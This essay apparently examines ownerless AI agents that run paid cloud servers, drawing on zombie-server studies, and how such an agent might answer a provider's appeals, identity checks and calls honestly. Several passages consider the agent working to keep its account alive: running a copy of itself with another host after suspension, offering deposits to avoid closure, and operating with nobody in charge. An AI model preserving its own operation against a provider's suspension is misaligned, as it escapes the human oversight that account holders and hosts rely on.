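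Two years later, *Zombie/Comatose Servers Redux* (Koomey and Taylor, 2017) repeated the exercise with data from 2015. The sample had more than 16,000 physical servers and 32,000 virtual machines, according to Koomey's *Our newest work on comatose/zombie servers, out this week*. Most cloud customers rent virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share hardware with others. Monitoring software recorded network traffic, processor and memory use, connections and user activity every five minutes. A machine counted as comatose if it showed no activity for six months or more.

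In companies that had done nothing about the problem, about a quarter of the physical servers and about 30% of the virtual machines were comatose. Koomey and Taylor describe six months of data, but the 5,760 intervals of 15 minutes they count in it cover only 60 days. The sample also wasn't random, because the data came from customers of TSO Logic, which sold software for finding idle servers. Koomey and Taylor advise against drawing precise conclusions from the data.

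Owners dealt with the machines once they knew about them. At the sites from the first study that stayed in the sample, the share of comatose servers fell from 34% to 8% in a year, after managers saw the extent of the waste. *The Case of the Zombie Servers*, from the American environmental group NRDC, gives the reasons such machines had stayed on: nobody knew they were unused, or nobody wanted to risk switching them off.

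The comparison with the translation agent is imperfect. A company that forgets a server still exists, and its staff can switch the machine off when they find it. The company usually owns the hardware, so there may be no monthly bill for that machine to prompt anybody to look. The agent's server has to be paid for every month from somebody's card or wallet. The agent is also busy, so Koomey and Taylor would have counted its server as active, and their figures can't be used to estimate how many working machines have nobody in charge.

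The studies do show that payment is poor evidence that anyone is monitoring a machine, since companies spent money for months on machines that did nothing. A cloud host has even less reason to check, because it would lose revenue by switching such machines off. Neglect can also put the agent's customers at risk. Koomey and Taylor warn that unattended servers seldom receive security updates, which makes them easy to break into. An agent might install its own updates, but if it didn't, a stranger could take over the server, and the host would then have good reason to contact the account holder.

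### When the agent writes back

If the agent can read the account's email and log in to the console, its answer should satisfy the provider when the problem is an ordinary technical one and the answer is good. Google Cloud asks customers who appeal against a warning or suspension to explain what caused the issue, what they did to resolve it, whether the behaviour was intentional and whether somebody had broken into the project. It also asks for the billing account number. The form has no question about whether a human is writing.

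In the phishing example, the agent could answer all of this truthfully. It could explain, with logs attached, that a customer submitted the text, that it failed to recognise the text as phishing, and that it has now deleted the page and added a filter. The question about intention is slightly awkward for software, but "no" is accurate on any view of what an AI agent can intend. Google answers most appeals within two business days, and its reviewers would probably prefer this reply to a vague apology from a human.

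Support staff may not notice that software wrote the appeal. Human customers also use AI to write to support desks, so a fluent reply at three in the morning doesn't prove who controls the account. The practical obstacle is access, because the agent has to be logged in with the owner's permissions to appeal. After a suspension, it would also need a copy of itself or a small helper program running with another host.

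Whether the agent's reply satisfies the contract, and not only the reviewer, depends on whom the agent represents. In the company-held case, it answers for the LLC that holds the account. In the orphaned case, it can arguably answer for the estate, as the estate's tool, even though no heir has asked it to. The self-registered agent has no customer to represent. AWS might still learn everything it wanted to know from that agent, despite having no contract with it, and in practice that would probably settle the query.

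### Documents, calls and signatures

Evidence of identity is harder to provide than an explanation. Google Cloud, for example, may require documents or a verification code to restore a suspended billing account. The agent could enter a code sent to a mailbox it controls, which would show only that it had access to the mailbox, as it would for any user. In the orphaned case, a request for documents would stop the agent, because it couldn't honestly use the dead founder's passport.

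A phone call would once have exposed the agent immediately, but AI systems can now hold a conversation by voice. An employee who checks an account usually begins by confirming the name of the person on the line, and an honest agent would have to say that it isn't the founder or any other person. The call could continue if the employee only wanted to know why traffic had doubled on Tuesday, but it would end there if the point was to establish that a person was responsible for the account.

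Whether the agent can sign a document depends on what the document commits the signer to. American law already lets software bind the person or company it acts for, so the agent could probably sign a routine form on behalf of the LLC. It could not truthfully sign a declaration that it is the account holder, or that an authorised officer has read the form. A handwritten signature is easy to imitate with a printer, but the imitation would be a forgery even if the business were harmless.

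How long the agent can keep its account therefore depends on what evidence the provider asks for. A provider that only wants problems fixed can deal with software indefinitely, but one that wants somebody to hold responsible will learn that there is nobody if it asks for proof and the agent doesn't lie.

### What an honest agent could tell its host

The agent doesn't have to say in every message that it has no owner. If the host asks about a phishing page, the agent can report only that it deleted the page. But AWS requires the information that customers provide through its website to be "accurate, complete, and not misleading", so signing a support ticket with the founder's name would break that rule. The agent could sign as "automated operator of the translation service" without being misleading, though an AWS employee might well ask who runs the operator.

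If AWS does ask, the agent's answer depends on how it came to have nobody in charge. If an LLC holds the account, the agent could name the LLC, describe itself as the company's software and admit that the company has no human members. These facts are consistent with holding a valid account, so the answer might be enough unless AWS insisted on a human contact. If the agent registered itself, it would have to say that no person opened the account. That would amount to admitting that the declaration at sign-up was false, or at least that no person was responsible for it, and AWS would have little reason to continue service.

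The orphaned agent could tell AWS that the founder who opened the account has died, that the business is solvent and that the agent has had no instructions since. It could also name the executor, if it knew who that was. AWS might close the account on 30 days' notice, or it might prefer to keep a paying customer while the estate arranged a transfer. The agent would improve its chances of keeping the account by offering a deposit, a limit on outgoing email and a date by which an heir would decide.

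It would be even better for the agent to write to the founder's family before AWS asked anything. An heir who took charge could update the contact details, apply to transfer the account and answer the phone. The heir might also decide that a translation business earning $60 a month wasn't worth the paperwork, and shut it down.
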